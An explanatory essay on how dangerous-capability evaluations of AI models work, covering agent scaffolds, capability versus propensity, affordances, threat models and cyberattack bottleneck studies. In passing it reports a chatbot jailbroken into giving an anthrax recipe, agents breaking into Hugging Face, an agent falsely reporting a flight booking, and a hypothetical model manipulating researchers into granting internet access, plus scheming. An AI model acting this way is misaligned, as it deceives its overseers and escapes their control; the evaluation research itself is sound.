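# How dangerous-capability evaluations decide which actions a model can take

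## What a dangerous-capability evaluation does

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could contribute to severe harm, such as by breaking into a computer network or helping someone make a biological weapon. The companies that build the most advanced models run these tests themselves, usually before a release. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also run them, as do independent organisations such as METR, which tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own. The results influence whether a company keeps training a model, whether it releases the model, and how tightly it guards it.

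Some of these tests are questions and answers. Many others give the model a computer, a goal and time to work, and the evaluators then check what changed on the computer. Understanding the second kind requires knowing how a program that only produces text can take actions.

### How a language model acts

A language model takes in text and continues it. Software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words, each with its own number), the model generates more tokens one at a time, and the software turns them back into words. The model only produces text, so a command it writes to delete a file has no effect until another program runs it.

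An agent is a model together with software that runs such commands. This software is called a scaffold, or harness, and the functions it makes available to the model are called tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The scaffold first assembles a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools. The list gives each tool's name, its purpose and the inputs the model must supply to use it. Codex's command-line tool, for instance, takes a command, the folder to run it in and a time limit. The model then produces either a message for the user or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the scaffold runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a message without a tool request.

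In a harmless example, a user asks an agent to find a holiday budget in a folder of documents. The scaffold sends this request to the model with a description of the command-line tool. The model responds with a request to run `ls`, which lists a folder's contents. The scaffold runs the command and adds the result to the prompt, which now lists two folders, `work` and `travel`, and a file of notes. The model then requests a listing of `travel`, and the scaffold returns two file names, `packing.txt` and `costs.csv`. The model requests the first few lines of `costs.csv`, which show columns for flights and hotels. It then writes a message giving the file's location, and the loop ends because the message contains no further request.

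The model received all its information as text and affected the computer only through commands that the scaffold executed. Without the command-line tool, the same model given the same request could at best explain to the user how to search. If the loop had stopped after one command, the model would have learned only the names of two folders. How the scaffold manages the length of the conversation also matters. A model can handle only a limited number of tokens at once, so Codex replaces a conversation that has grown too long with a condensed version. If that version omits a folder the model has already searched, the model may well search it again.

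A model's action space is the set of actions it can take in a test. The model's tools, the machine they connect to, the time and number of attempts allowed, and the model's affordances all limit this space. Affordances are resources in the model's surroundings, such as an internet connection, through which it can affect the world.

An evaluation runs the same loop with a different goal, such as reading a protected file on a server that the evaluators built for the purpose. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a test with fixed inputs and a criterion for success, and a trial as one attempt at it. Evaluators run several trials because the same model may succeed on one and fail on the next. The outcome is the state of the environment at the end of a trial, which may not match what the model reports. In Anthropic's example, an agent says it has booked a flight when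 the database holds no reservation. An agent could likewise report a break-in that never happened. Anthropic also points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the scaffold working together. The score therefore measures the combination, although the people waiting for it mostly want to know about the model.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently it performs them, "in specific conditions". Everyday talk about what a model "can do" usually leaves out those conditions. Propensity is a separate property, which describes what a model tends to do when it has more than one option. A model that can write working malicious software but refuses nearly every request for it has a high capability and a low propensity.

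Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues organised the field around this distinction in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023). They came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes. They proposed dangerous-capability evaluations to find out whether a model could cause harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, and alignment evaluations to find out whether it would. The practice is slightly older than the paper, as ARC Evals, which later became METR, had already tested GPT-4 and Claude for the ability to spread and sustain themselves before either model's wider release.

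Their cautious rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its own aims turn out to be bad. The rule covers models that refuse harmful requests, because refusals can be overcome. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes researchers at the AI Security Institute asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. It declined, but produced a recipe after they bombarded it with thousands of automated prompts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that drew on more than 100 conference participants, cites a competition that found over 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI systems in public use. A developer that has measured a model's capabilities knows what it could do if its refusals failed.

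*PropensityBench* (2025) tests propensity rather than capability. It gives a model simulated tools, some safe and some harmful, tells it explicitly that both kinds achieve the same final objective, and tracks which ones it uses. The test assumes that the model can operate the tools, so the result does not measure skill. In a capability evaluation, evaluators try to remove any reluctance so that they can measure the model's skill.

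Dangerous-capability evaluations can only try to measure what a model is able to do, because a failed trial does not show why the model failed. The model may have lacked the skill, declined the task, or given up early. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues more generally that some failures come from tendencies that distort a system's decisions, even when the system has the ability to succeed. The paper says researchers have had standard models for comparing ability with task difficulty but no formal equivalent for measuring tendencies, and it proposes one.

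Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance on a task. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the main techniques as improving prompts, providing tools such as a command line or internet access, choosing the best of several answers, adding a scaffold that guides the work, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. The institute estimates that elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in the computation used in training. Shevlane and colleagues note that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could raise its performance significantly. Any test from those first months would have scored the same model too low.

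A failure, then, shows only that a model did not succeed with those tools, on those attempts, under those evaluators. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* concludes that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. Success is better evidence, but the task in the test may be much easier than causing the harm it stands for. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has paid for several of the tests in use, asked researchers in 2025 for tests hard enough to "rule in" a risk, meaning that a strong score would be compelling evidence of the ability to cause serious harm.

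### The dangers that evaluators test for

Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous capabilities: cyberattack, deception, persuasion, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-range planning, AI development, situational awareness (such as telling a test from real use) and self-proliferation (escaping from a computer, earning money and running more copies of itself). Practice since then has been narrower. According to *FUSE* (2026), a later framework for such tests, Phuong and colleagues turned the proposal into working tests of cyberattack, self-proliferation and a model's reasoning about itself. *FUSE* also mentions METR's autonomous tasks and the system cards in which developers publish their own findings. Bengio and colleagues found that most companies' safety policies concentrate on weapons of mass harm, cyberattack and autonomous behaviour. Persuasion now gets less attention,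 and OpenAI moved it out of its main framework in 2025 and now handles it through usage rules and misuse investigations.

Tests of cyberattack can come closest to the real thing because the whole attack takes place on computers, from finding a software flaw and writing code that exploits it to moving through the network while evading detection. With biological and chemical weapons, the worry is mostly that a model could help a person, so evaluators ask it about laboratory work or compare people who have the model with people who do not. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* cites a finding that leading models had overtaken PhD-level experts at assisting with virology protocols. For autonomous operation, evaluators test whether a model could get money and computing power, copy itself and keep running without human help.

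Open Philanthropy gives two reasons for also testing skill in AI research, even though it doesn't kill people directly. A system that could do the work of leading AI researchers might speed up progress too much for society to respond. Skill in AI research also probably appears earlier than skill in other research, including weapons development.

### Thresholds and the decisions that hang on them

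To decide how to act on a score, a company needs a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it has committed in advance to add safeguards or hold the model back. Bengio and colleagues describe these as if-then commitments. For example, if a model could meaningfully help novices make and use a biological or chemical weapon, then the developer brings in tighter security, restrictions on use and live monitoring.

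OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High when it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and it then needs adequate safeguards before release. It reaches Critical when it could create new routes to severe harm, and it then needs safeguards during development as well. For cyberattack, Critical means roughly that the model can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-defended targets, with little or no human guidance.

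Shevlane and colleagues expected evaluations to inform decisions about training, release, security, and what developers tell outsiders. Companies have since made major decisions of each kind, and regulations such as the EU's AI Act now require developers to assess risks from dangerous capabilities. In April 2026 Anthropic announced its Mythos model but did not release it to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in networks around the world. The AI Security Institute, which had access for testing, published its own findings six days later. *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI concluded from preliminary tests that it could not rule out the Critical level of cyber capability for Astra, a model then in development. OpenAI paused work with Astra that did not meet stricter security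 rules and planned to have government agencies and independent organisations test the model before release.

OpenAI had not established that Astra was that capable, but it acted because it could not rule this out, as several developers had done with earlier models in 2025. Other decisions have more than one cause. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a pause that followed both the Astra results and an incident in which OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A company may also hold a model back for reasons other than capability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and that it now wants stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, which concerns a model's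 propensities.

### One model, two results

Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model can exploit a simple flaw in a program. They paste the program's code into the prompt and ask for an input that will make the program print a secret phrase. In the first version of the test, the model has no tools. It describes the flaw correctly, but its input is four characters too short and the program prints nothing. It fails in a similar way in all ten trials. In the second version, the evaluators give the same model, with its weights unchanged, a command line. Its first input is again too short, but this time the error message is added to the prompt. The model tries longer inputs, and the fifth makes the program print the phrase. With the command line, the model succeeds in nine out of ten trials.

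It is debatable whether the result with a command line or the one without it better describes the model. The command line isn't part of the model, and an evaluator who adds one could keep adding resources, such as a better debugger, a second model to check the first, or a week to work instead of an hour. But hardly any real attacker would work without a command line. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the AI Security Institute gave its agents internet access in cyber tests for a similar reason, to match the tools an attacker would have.

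*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) sorts tests by what they give the agent: text alone, a fixed set of tools, open-ended tools such as a command line, or planning with a lasting memory. It warns that a model that is safe with text alone may become unsafe once it has tools. Shevlane and colleagues recommended testing models both with and without such additions, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* asks evaluators to document the set-up they used. An evaluator who follows all of this advice could still have two results to compare with one threshold. If the threshold is the ability to exploit simple flaws unaided, the model falls below it when tested without the additions and above it when tested with them.

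## What it means to say that a model can do something

The two results for the same flaw are consistent. "The model can exploit this flaw" is an incomplete claim until someone specifies what the model has to work with, and ordinary claims about what people can do are incomplete in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes a tennis player who is miles from any court and has no racquet or ball. She can serve in the sense that she has learned how and has done it many times, but nothing she could do at that moment would be a serve. Philosophers say that she has the general ability but lacks the specific one.

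### Affordances and three kinds of capability

In 2023, *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* drew a finer distinction, between an AI system's capabilities and its affordances. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, wanted to know what auditors should check, and much of their answer depends on affordances. The psychologist J.J. Gibson had used the word for what things offer to whoever might act on them, such as the walkability of a trail. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* explains that an AI system's affordances, such as an internet connection, determine which capabilities it has the opportunity to express in its current situation.

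Sharkey and colleagues then define three sets of behaviours. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it could do right now, with the affordances it has. Its reachable capabilities are the contextual ones plus whatever it could do with further affordances it could obtain from its current situation.

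For example, a trained chatbot whose files are in cold storage is absolutely capable of chatting but cannot chat until someone loads it onto a computer. A model may be absolutely capable of browsing the web but lack the contextual capability because it has no internet connection. A model such as GPT-4 may be unable to add two six-digit numbers, but if it can browse the web, it can find an online calculator, which makes the addition a reachable capability.

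| Behaviour and situation | Contextual | Reachable | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting, from cold storage | No | No | Yes |
| Browsing, without a connection | No | Only if the model could obtain a connection | Yes |
| Six-digit addition, with a web browser | No | Yes | Yes |

Every contextual capability is also reachable, and every reachable capability is also absolute. Giving a system more affordances enlarges the contextual and reachable sets but not the absolute set. Training on a fixed collection of text may greatly enlarge the absolute set but hardly changes the other two, because the model can only output predictions during training. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes absolute capability as a ceiling and says that affordances partly determine how close to it a system can get. Connecting an agent to the internet therefore changes what the agent can do without changing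 the model, and Sharkey and colleagues recommend an audit before any such change.

The boundary between contextual and reachable capabilities is blurry. A model that already has a browser can easily reach an online calculator, so one could count the calculator among its current affordances. The distinction matters more when people meant to withhold the extra affordance. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a system whose only link to the world is a terminal through which researchers talk to it. If it were capable enough, it might manipulate them into giving it internet access. Its reachable capabilities would be dangerously large even though its contextual ones were small, so evaluators could not rely on the list of tools at the start of the test to predict what the system might end up using.

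### The highest success rate any scaffold could reach

Sets only record whether a behaviour is in or out, whereas evaluators mostly report success rates. The notation below is not Sharkey and colleagues' and is not standard in the field, but it makes it easier to see what a success rate is evidence for. Take a particular task. Let m be a model with fixed weights, T the tools that the evaluators permit, E the environment and B the budget of tokens, time and attempts. Then:

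A model's capability, C(m | T, E, B), is the highest success rate that any scaffold using tools T reaches with model m in environment E within budget B.

As a formula, C(m | T, E, B) = max p(m, s, E), where s ranges over all scaffolds that use no tool outside T and stay within B, and p is the share of trials that would succeed in the long run. "Using tools T" means that the scaffold may offer the model any of those tools but doesn't have to offer all of them.

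Prompts and settings count as part of the scaffold here. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin draw the same boundary around the model in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They define the model as the mathematical function that scores possible next tokens, and treat everything else, even the software that splits text into tokens, as a background condition. They regard this boundary as largely a convention, but a useful one because it gives clear answers. If a filter blocks every harmful output, for example, the product made of model and filter cannot produce one, but the model keeps its ability, which the filter only masks. In the notation, C ranges over scaffolds with and without the filter, so adding a filter to the product does not lower C.

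C is closest to reachable capability. If the environment includes a web page with a calculator and the budget leaves time to find it, a trial in which the model finds it and adds the numbers correctly counts as a success.

Adding a tool can never lower C. Suppose the evaluators permit a debugger (a program for stepping through another program to see what it does) as well as a command line. Every earlier scaffold is still available, because a scaffold can leave the debugger out of the list of tools it shows the model. C is now the maximum over all the old scaffolds and some new ones, so it cannot be smaller than before. A larger budget can't lower C either, because a scaffold can stop before using all of it. But adding a defender to the network changes the environment, and that may well lower C.

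A score from a single scaffold can understate what a model can do. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 easy questions each, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. The models answered 98.2% correctly without any tool, but only 63.5% when they had access to a related tool that could not supply the answer, such as a lookup service for astronomical data. Two of the six barely changed, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite dropped from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. It correctly identified an anemometer when it had no tool, but replied that it could only provide weather information when a tool was available.

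The model had not lost the ability to say what an anemometer was. One added sentence of instruction about the tool's scope brought Flash-Lite back up to 64.4%, and a scaffold that hid the tool would have restored the original score, so C for these questions had not fallen. Because these are general-knowledge questions, they give no reason to expect a drop of the same size in a hacking test. But *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports a similar effect in a stronger model. Access to tools cut Gemini 3's score on simple problems by 11.49%, which the paper attributes to needless calls cluttering the model's context.

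Other parts of a scaffold can also lower a model's score. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five common parts: planning instructions, tools, memory, step-by-step reasoning and self-review. On school mathematics problems, a small Llama model scored 0.24 with all five and 0.43 with the best three. On a second test, which required combining facts to answer questions, the penalty for using all five was smaller in a larger Llama model and indistinguishable from noise in Claude Haiku 4.5. Stronger models may be better at ignoring what they don't need, although Liu warns that so few models cannot establish a trend.

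A score from one scaffold is therefore a lower bound on C. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) notes that METR treats its own published figures as reasonable lower bounds. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), by researchers at the AI Security Institute, also describes its results as a conservative lower bound.

### An example with numbers

Suppose a model must recover a protected file from a test server, using at most 200,000 tokens per trial. The evaluators have two scaffolds. The plain one lists every permitted tool and gives no advice. The guided one adds a page on when to use each tool. Suppose also, unrealistically, that the only scaffolds anyone could write are these two and versions of them that hide the debugger. All the numbers are invented.

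| | Command line only | Command line and debugger |
|---|---|---|
| Plain scaffold | 40% | 30% |
| Guided scaffold | 45% | 65% |
| C (the highest available) | 45% | 65% |

Adding the debugger raises C from 45% to 65%. But an evaluator who has only the plain scaffold sees the score fall from 40% to 30%, because the model wastes tokens stepping through irrelevant code. She could easily conclude that debuggers don't help this model. If the company's threshold were a 50% success rate, only one of the four measurements would put the model above it.

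Suppose the guided scaffold had scored only 35% with the debugger. C would have stayed at 45%, because the evaluators could hide the debugger and return to their best result without it.

The percentages in the table are long-run rates, which evaluators can't observe directly. If they run the guided scaffold with the debugger ten times, they will see eight or more successes about a quarter of the time, and would then report at least 80% when C is 65%. A measured score must therefore be adjusted for chance before it can be used as a lower bound on C. After eight successes in ten trials, evaluators can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least about 49%. Trying many scaffolds on the same few trials and reporting the best score makes an overestimate more likely, because the highest score is partly due to luck. Running the best-scoring scaffold again on fresh trials removes that bias.

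### Why the highest score rather than the average

Other researchers define capability by averaging over conditions instead of taking a maximum. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that a score is evidence of capability only if the evaluator already has a theory of what being capable means, and that most evaluators never state theirs. They find that nearly all AI tests rely on a theory from the testing of people, in which an observed score equals a true score plus random error. They object that much of a model's error isn't random, because it shifts systematically with the wording of the question, the settings and the surrounding conversation. They therefore add a term for the effect of wording and assume that it averages out to zero over all the natural ways of asking the same question, so that averaging leaves the model's capability.

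In the invented example, averaging the two scaffolds with the debugger gives 47.5%, which is below the threshold, while the maximum of 65% is above it. An average suits a company that wants to know how well a product will serve ordinary customers, who will phrase their requests in many ways. An attacker, however, can try several scaffolds and keep the one that works. For dangerous capabilities, the maximum therefore seems closer to what evaluators need to know, although the best scaffold could be one that no attacker would ever find. Jo and Wilson do not hold that any one theory is strictly better than the rest.

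### Where the definitions run into trouble

Absolute capability is the largest value of C over every imaginable set of tools, every environment and every budget. A test covers only one or a few of these combinations, so Sharkey and colleagues accept that tests of behaviour can never show conclusively that something lies outside a system's absolute capabilities. They hoped that researchers would eventually be able to examine the network's internal structure instead. If it showed no knowledge of dangerous pathogens, for example, researchers could predict that the system could not explain how to make a biological weapon. In 2023 they considered the methods for doing this inadequate.

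Even a perfect view of the network would not show everything a model can do, because a model can learn from what it reads during a task. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a model with no hacking skill that gains some from a software manual in its prompt. They count the prompt as part of the system, so the manual changes the system's absolute capabilities. But they count internet access as an affordance, which leaves absolute capabilities unchanged, even though the model might use it to download the same manual. Under their definitions, the manual's effect on absolute capabilities therefore depends on how the model gets it. In the notation, a manual in the prompt is part of the scaffold and a manual on a website is part of the environment, and C includes successes with either.

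The phrase "any hypothetical set of affordances" is a more serious problem. It allows a machine that breaks into any computer when it receives the word "go", so every model that can output "go" would be absolutely capable of breaking into any computer. C has a similar defect, because it is 100% for almost any model if T contains such a machine. A scaffold is software, so someone could also write one that already contains the answer.

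Harding and Sharadin discuss this difficulty for what they call the orthodox analysis, which they believe most people in the field hold without stating it. According to this analysis, a model can do something if there are some background conditions in which it reliably succeeds. C has the same form. They object that the success may come from the conditions rather than the model. For example, a model told to output 57 whatever the question will answer 23 plus 34 correctly without adding anything. They propose counting only the attempts in which the model was trying, in the deliberately weak sense that the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at the task. An evaluator can check this by changing the input. The answer should change if the numbers change and stay the same if only the wording changes.

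This check works well against scaffolds that contain the answer. If the evaluators put a new secret phrase on the server before each trial, a scaffold that stores the old phrase will fail. C should therefore be limited to scaffolds that still work after such changes. But the check doesn't exclude tools that do the whole job. An online calculator also gives the right answer for new numbers, and a model that uses it is, in any reasonable sense, trying to add.

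### Dividing the credit between model and tool

One way to measure how much a model contributes is to replace it with a simple script and see how far the success rate falls. Suppose an automatic break-in tool succeeds in 70% of trials when a script runs it and in 75% when a model does. The model adds only 5 points. Now suppose the tool is a debugger, which a script cannot use to do anything useful. The script succeeds in 0% of trials, while the model succeeds in 20% without the debugger and 80% with it. Removing the model lowers the success rate by 80 points, and removing the debugger lowers it by 60. These drops add up to 140 points, but the model and debugger together achieve only 80, so the drops can't be treated as each one's share of the result.

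The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the total effect into shares that add up. Each contributor's share is its average effect over all the orders in which the contributors could join. In the debugger case, the model adds 20 points if it joins first and 80 if it joins second, which averages to 50. The debugger adds 0 if it joins first and 60 if it joins second, which averages to 30. Liu used this method on the five scaffold parts and found that tools accounted for 70% of the total effect on the question-answering test, while planning instructions had a negative value. Self-review had almost no effect on that test but clearly helped on the mathematics problems, so a part's share depends on the task. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) applies the same idea to individual tools, and tests only a sample of the combinations because their number doubles with every tool.

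Both studies include the model in every combination, so their results divide credit only among the things around it. An evaluator could also measure the model's share by running a script or a much weaker model in its place. Even then, a fair share may not be what a release decision needs. If attackers already have the debugger but not the model, releasing the model takes them from 0% to 80%, a change that the figure of 50 doesn't describe. The more useful quantity is what researchers call marginal risk, the difference the model makes to people who already have everything else.

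In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) avoid having to separate a model's contribution from that of outside help. Attackers in their experiments may retrain a model and rework its scaffold, but they get no external assistance, such as outside knowledge or a stronger model. Every improvement has to come from the model's own attempts and the feedback it gets from the environment. The researchers exclude outside information because it would make it unclear whether a risk came from the model or from the source of the information. That distinction matters for legal liability, where a court may ask what caused a harm. The researchers refer to marginal risk as another way to approach the question.

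Their rule makes a good result easy to interpret, because the result can't have come from an encyclopedia or a better model. Adding six-digit numbers with an online calculator would not count. But real attackers read manuals and can pay for stronger models, so a result under this rule probably understates what they could achieve. The rule also doesn't remove all human help, since the agent in the experiments starts from a scaffold that other researchers built for hacking competitions. Wei and colleagues leave it to future work to widen the set-up and account separately for what the model and the outside source contribute.

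### A framework that uses the words differently

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) draws the line between capabilities and affordances differently from Sharkey and colleagues. It presents the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, which helps organisations decide which safeguards an AI agent needs before they deploy it. The framework defines a capability as an action that the agent can carry out by itself with the tools and resources it has, such as running code or modifying documents. Following Gaver (1991), it defines affordances as properties of the external environment that make actions possible. It then classifies the parts of the agent as affordances, including its tools, its memory and the language model itself.

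Khoo and colleagues list "Internet & Search Access" as a capability, although internet access is one of Sharkey and colleagues' standard examples of an affordance. If an administrator disconnected an agent from the web, Khoo and colleagues would say that it had lost a capability, while Sharkey and colleagues would say that it had lost an affordance and that its absolute capabilities were unchanged.

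Khoo and colleagues have practical reasons for their choice. Many search tools allow the same action, while a single connection to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, allows many. A list of actions therefore stays useful as products change, and people without technical training can follow it. An organisation choosing safeguards can sensibly start with the actions open to the agent. These are close to what evaluators call the action space, but listing them leaves out most of what a dangerous-capability evaluation measures. Two agents with the same command line, one built on a weak model and the other on a strong one, would both have the capability that the framework calls code execution. For a difficult attack, however, C could be near zero for the weak model and near 100% for the strong one.

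## Choosing tools and environments from a threat model

To measure what a model can do in an attack, evaluators must first choose its tools, environment and budget. They usually base these choices on a threat model, which describes who might cause a harm, with what resources and by which steps. They can use it to justify including a debugger but not the administrator's password, or allowing a week rather than a year.

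### From a feared harm to a test

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) explains how Google DeepMind bases its evaluations on a threat model. Threat modellers first describe who might misuse a model and why. They then work out what the model would offer those people, and write realistic accounts of the most plausible paths to severe harm and the damage each would do. From these accounts they set the capability threshold at the point where access to the model would make someone significantly more able to cause severe harm than existing tools do. Finally, they choose proxy tasks, which are safe or affordable stand-ins for steps on these paths, and measure how well the model performs them.

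Most of the difficulty is in making a threshold specific enough to test. Shah and colleagues give the example of a model that can help an amateur build a biological weapon in a way that meaningfully increases the amateur's ability to cause severe harm. Before writing a test for this, evaluators have to decide which weapons count and how much help is meaningful. Shah and colleagues say this takes an enormous amount of threat modelling.

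The description of the actor needs the same care. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, compares how twelve developers' safety policies describe the people who might misuse their models. Magic, a company that builds AI for programming, describes a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. A test designer can use those figures to set a budget and a deadline. Other policies mention "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without explaining the terms, and those of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia don't describe any actor.

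Zhang proposes that developers describe each actor by six attributes: skill with AI, knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, equipment, money and time. Developers would write this description before running the test, much as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial, so that nobody can choose the actor to suit the result.

### Finding the steps that hold an attacker back

A model adds most to the danger at the steps an attacker can't already manage. Suppose an attack requires four steps to succeed, and their chances are 90%, 10%, 80% and 90%. Multiplying these gives the whole attack about a 6.5% chance of success. A model that made the first step certain would raise this only to 7.2%, while a model that raised the second step from 10% to 50% would raise it to 32.4%. A test of the first step would therefore be a poor measure of the risk, however well the model did.

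Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) multiply probabilities in this way to model nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They leave out steps whose failure would not ruin the attack, and they don't subdivide steps that nearly always succeed, because the extra detail would barely change the result. They also leave out unrealistic combinations of attacker and target, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. Multiplying the probabilities is a simplification, because real attackers who fail at one step can often find a way round it.

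*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) looks for the difficult steps in an attack by measuring their cost. The Google DeepMind team analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of other incidents. They chose seven types of attack that were common, harmful and likely to benefit from AI, including phishing, malware and attacks on previously unknown software flaws. They then divided attacks into seven standard phases, starting with reconnaissance (gathering information about the target) and weaponisation (preparing the means of attack) and ending with the attacker's goal, such as stealing data.

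To find out which phases were expensive, the researchers asked ten security experts at Google to estimate how many working days and how much in direct expenses a colleague of median skill, working without AI, would need for each phase of thirteen major attacks from 2010 onwards. The researchers converted the days into dollars using a salary of $500,000, and called a phase a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

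Weaponisation accounted for about 36% of the resources on average and was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen attacks. Reconnaissance accounted for 19% and was a bottleneck in seven. Installing software on the victim's machines took only about 3%, which is all an attacker would save if a model automated this phase completely. With so few cases, a single attack can shift the averages considerably. For example, excluding the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020 lowers the final phase's average share from 17.6% to 11%.

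The survey also measured bottlenecks for one kind of attacker, a Google security expert. A phase that takes such an expert two days may be impossible for a beginner, and an attacker may be able to cheaply buy software that would be expensive to write. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes that bottleneck assessments depend on experts to identify the relevant capabilities. If the experts overlook a step, the test will probably omit it. The list also goes out of date because, as the Forum points out in its work on cyber thresholds, people keep finding new flaws and patching old ones.

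### Building tasks for those steps

Rodriguez and colleagues next selected 50 unpublished hacking challenges from Pattern Labs, a company that builds such tests. Each challenge targeted one or more bottlenecks. In some, the model had to find and exploit a flaw in a single machine or service. In others, it had to avoid detection by security software or reach a broader goal in a simulated network. The researchers gave the model a goal, details of the environment and a command line, and let it run up to 30 commands, one per turn. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now well behind the leading models, solved 11 of the 50.

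The details of the environment may have spared the model some of the reconnaissance a real attacker would have to do. But the limit of 30 commands is tighter than any real attacker faces, and the paper doesn't relate it to anyone's resources. These two differences would affect the score in opposite directions, and the score alone does not show which mattered more.

Separate challenges also leave out much of the work of linking one step to the next. Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, tries to include this work in *CyScenarioBench*. Its staff analyse a real incident and turn the attacker's decisions into an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes to a goal and what each step requires. They then build a new network with those routes, so that the model can't rely on having read about the original. A test can cover a single step, one branch of the tree or the whole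 campaign. The larger environments include security monitoring that reacts to the attacker, and simulated employees who vary in how easily they are fooled.

Irregular argues that tests of separate tasks underestimate the risk. They seem at least as likely to overestimate it, because Irregular also reports that models often do well on separate tasks but fail to carry them out in sequence.

### How the actor changes the list

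*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), uses the image of a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The rungs of the ladder are whatever the actor can use to reach the gate, such as expertise, money, equipment and staff. Every actor starts with some rungs, and a model may add others. A model could give the same rung to a state weapons programme and a curious student, but only the state would reach the gate.

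The guide lists six things for evaluators to measure:

- the harm and the point at which it becomes feasible
- the actor and the resources it already has
- the bottleneck that the model weakens
- the change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise
- the human work and physical obstacles that remain
- whether the same ability would also help defenders

The guide's second item implies that evaluators should supply what the actor already has and leave the model to supply the rest, though the guide presents no experiments of its own.

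A test that models a novice attacker needs to supply very little. The attacker in *FUSE* has general scientific literacy and can question a commercial model as often as necessary, but has no expertise in the field and no laboratory. A conversation with the model suits this attacker, although *FUSE* takes its prompts from expert-prepared material, which gives the novice some extra help. The framework excludes long autonomous work, so its results don't cover a novice who hands the whole job to an agent. Irregular expects people with little technical knowledge to do that, delegating the planning and troubleshooting to the model. A cyber test of this threat would give an agent that anyone can download a goal in plain language and no expert hints.

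A well-funded group can hire specialists, write its own scaffold, practise on copies of the target's software and keep going for months. Evaluators testing for this threat need to allow custom tools, a large budget and an expert who corrects the model's mistakes. They may also need to allow retraining.

An attacker can have expertise but little money. One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised microbiologist who works alone in a shared university laboratory, with less than $1,000 and one to six months. This person doesn't need a model to explain microbiology, so Zhang suggests testing whether the model helps with planning, and recruiting trained biologists rather than students for any study with human participants.

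The actor may also be the model itself, working inside its developer's systems. The developer can then look up the model's actual permissions instead of estimating a criminal's budget. It should list the code the model can read and change, the computers it can use, the people it can message, whether it keeps a memory between tasks, and who reviews its work.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes what happens when this information is missing. The reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developer doesn't want. The argument applied to "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell whether the "model" included a scaffold, memory or tools, which teams would use it, or whether "internal" meant Google DeepMind or all of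 Google, with about 185,000 employees. Tests of a model that can only run commands in an empty folder are a poor guide to what the same model could do with permission to change software that Google ships to the public.

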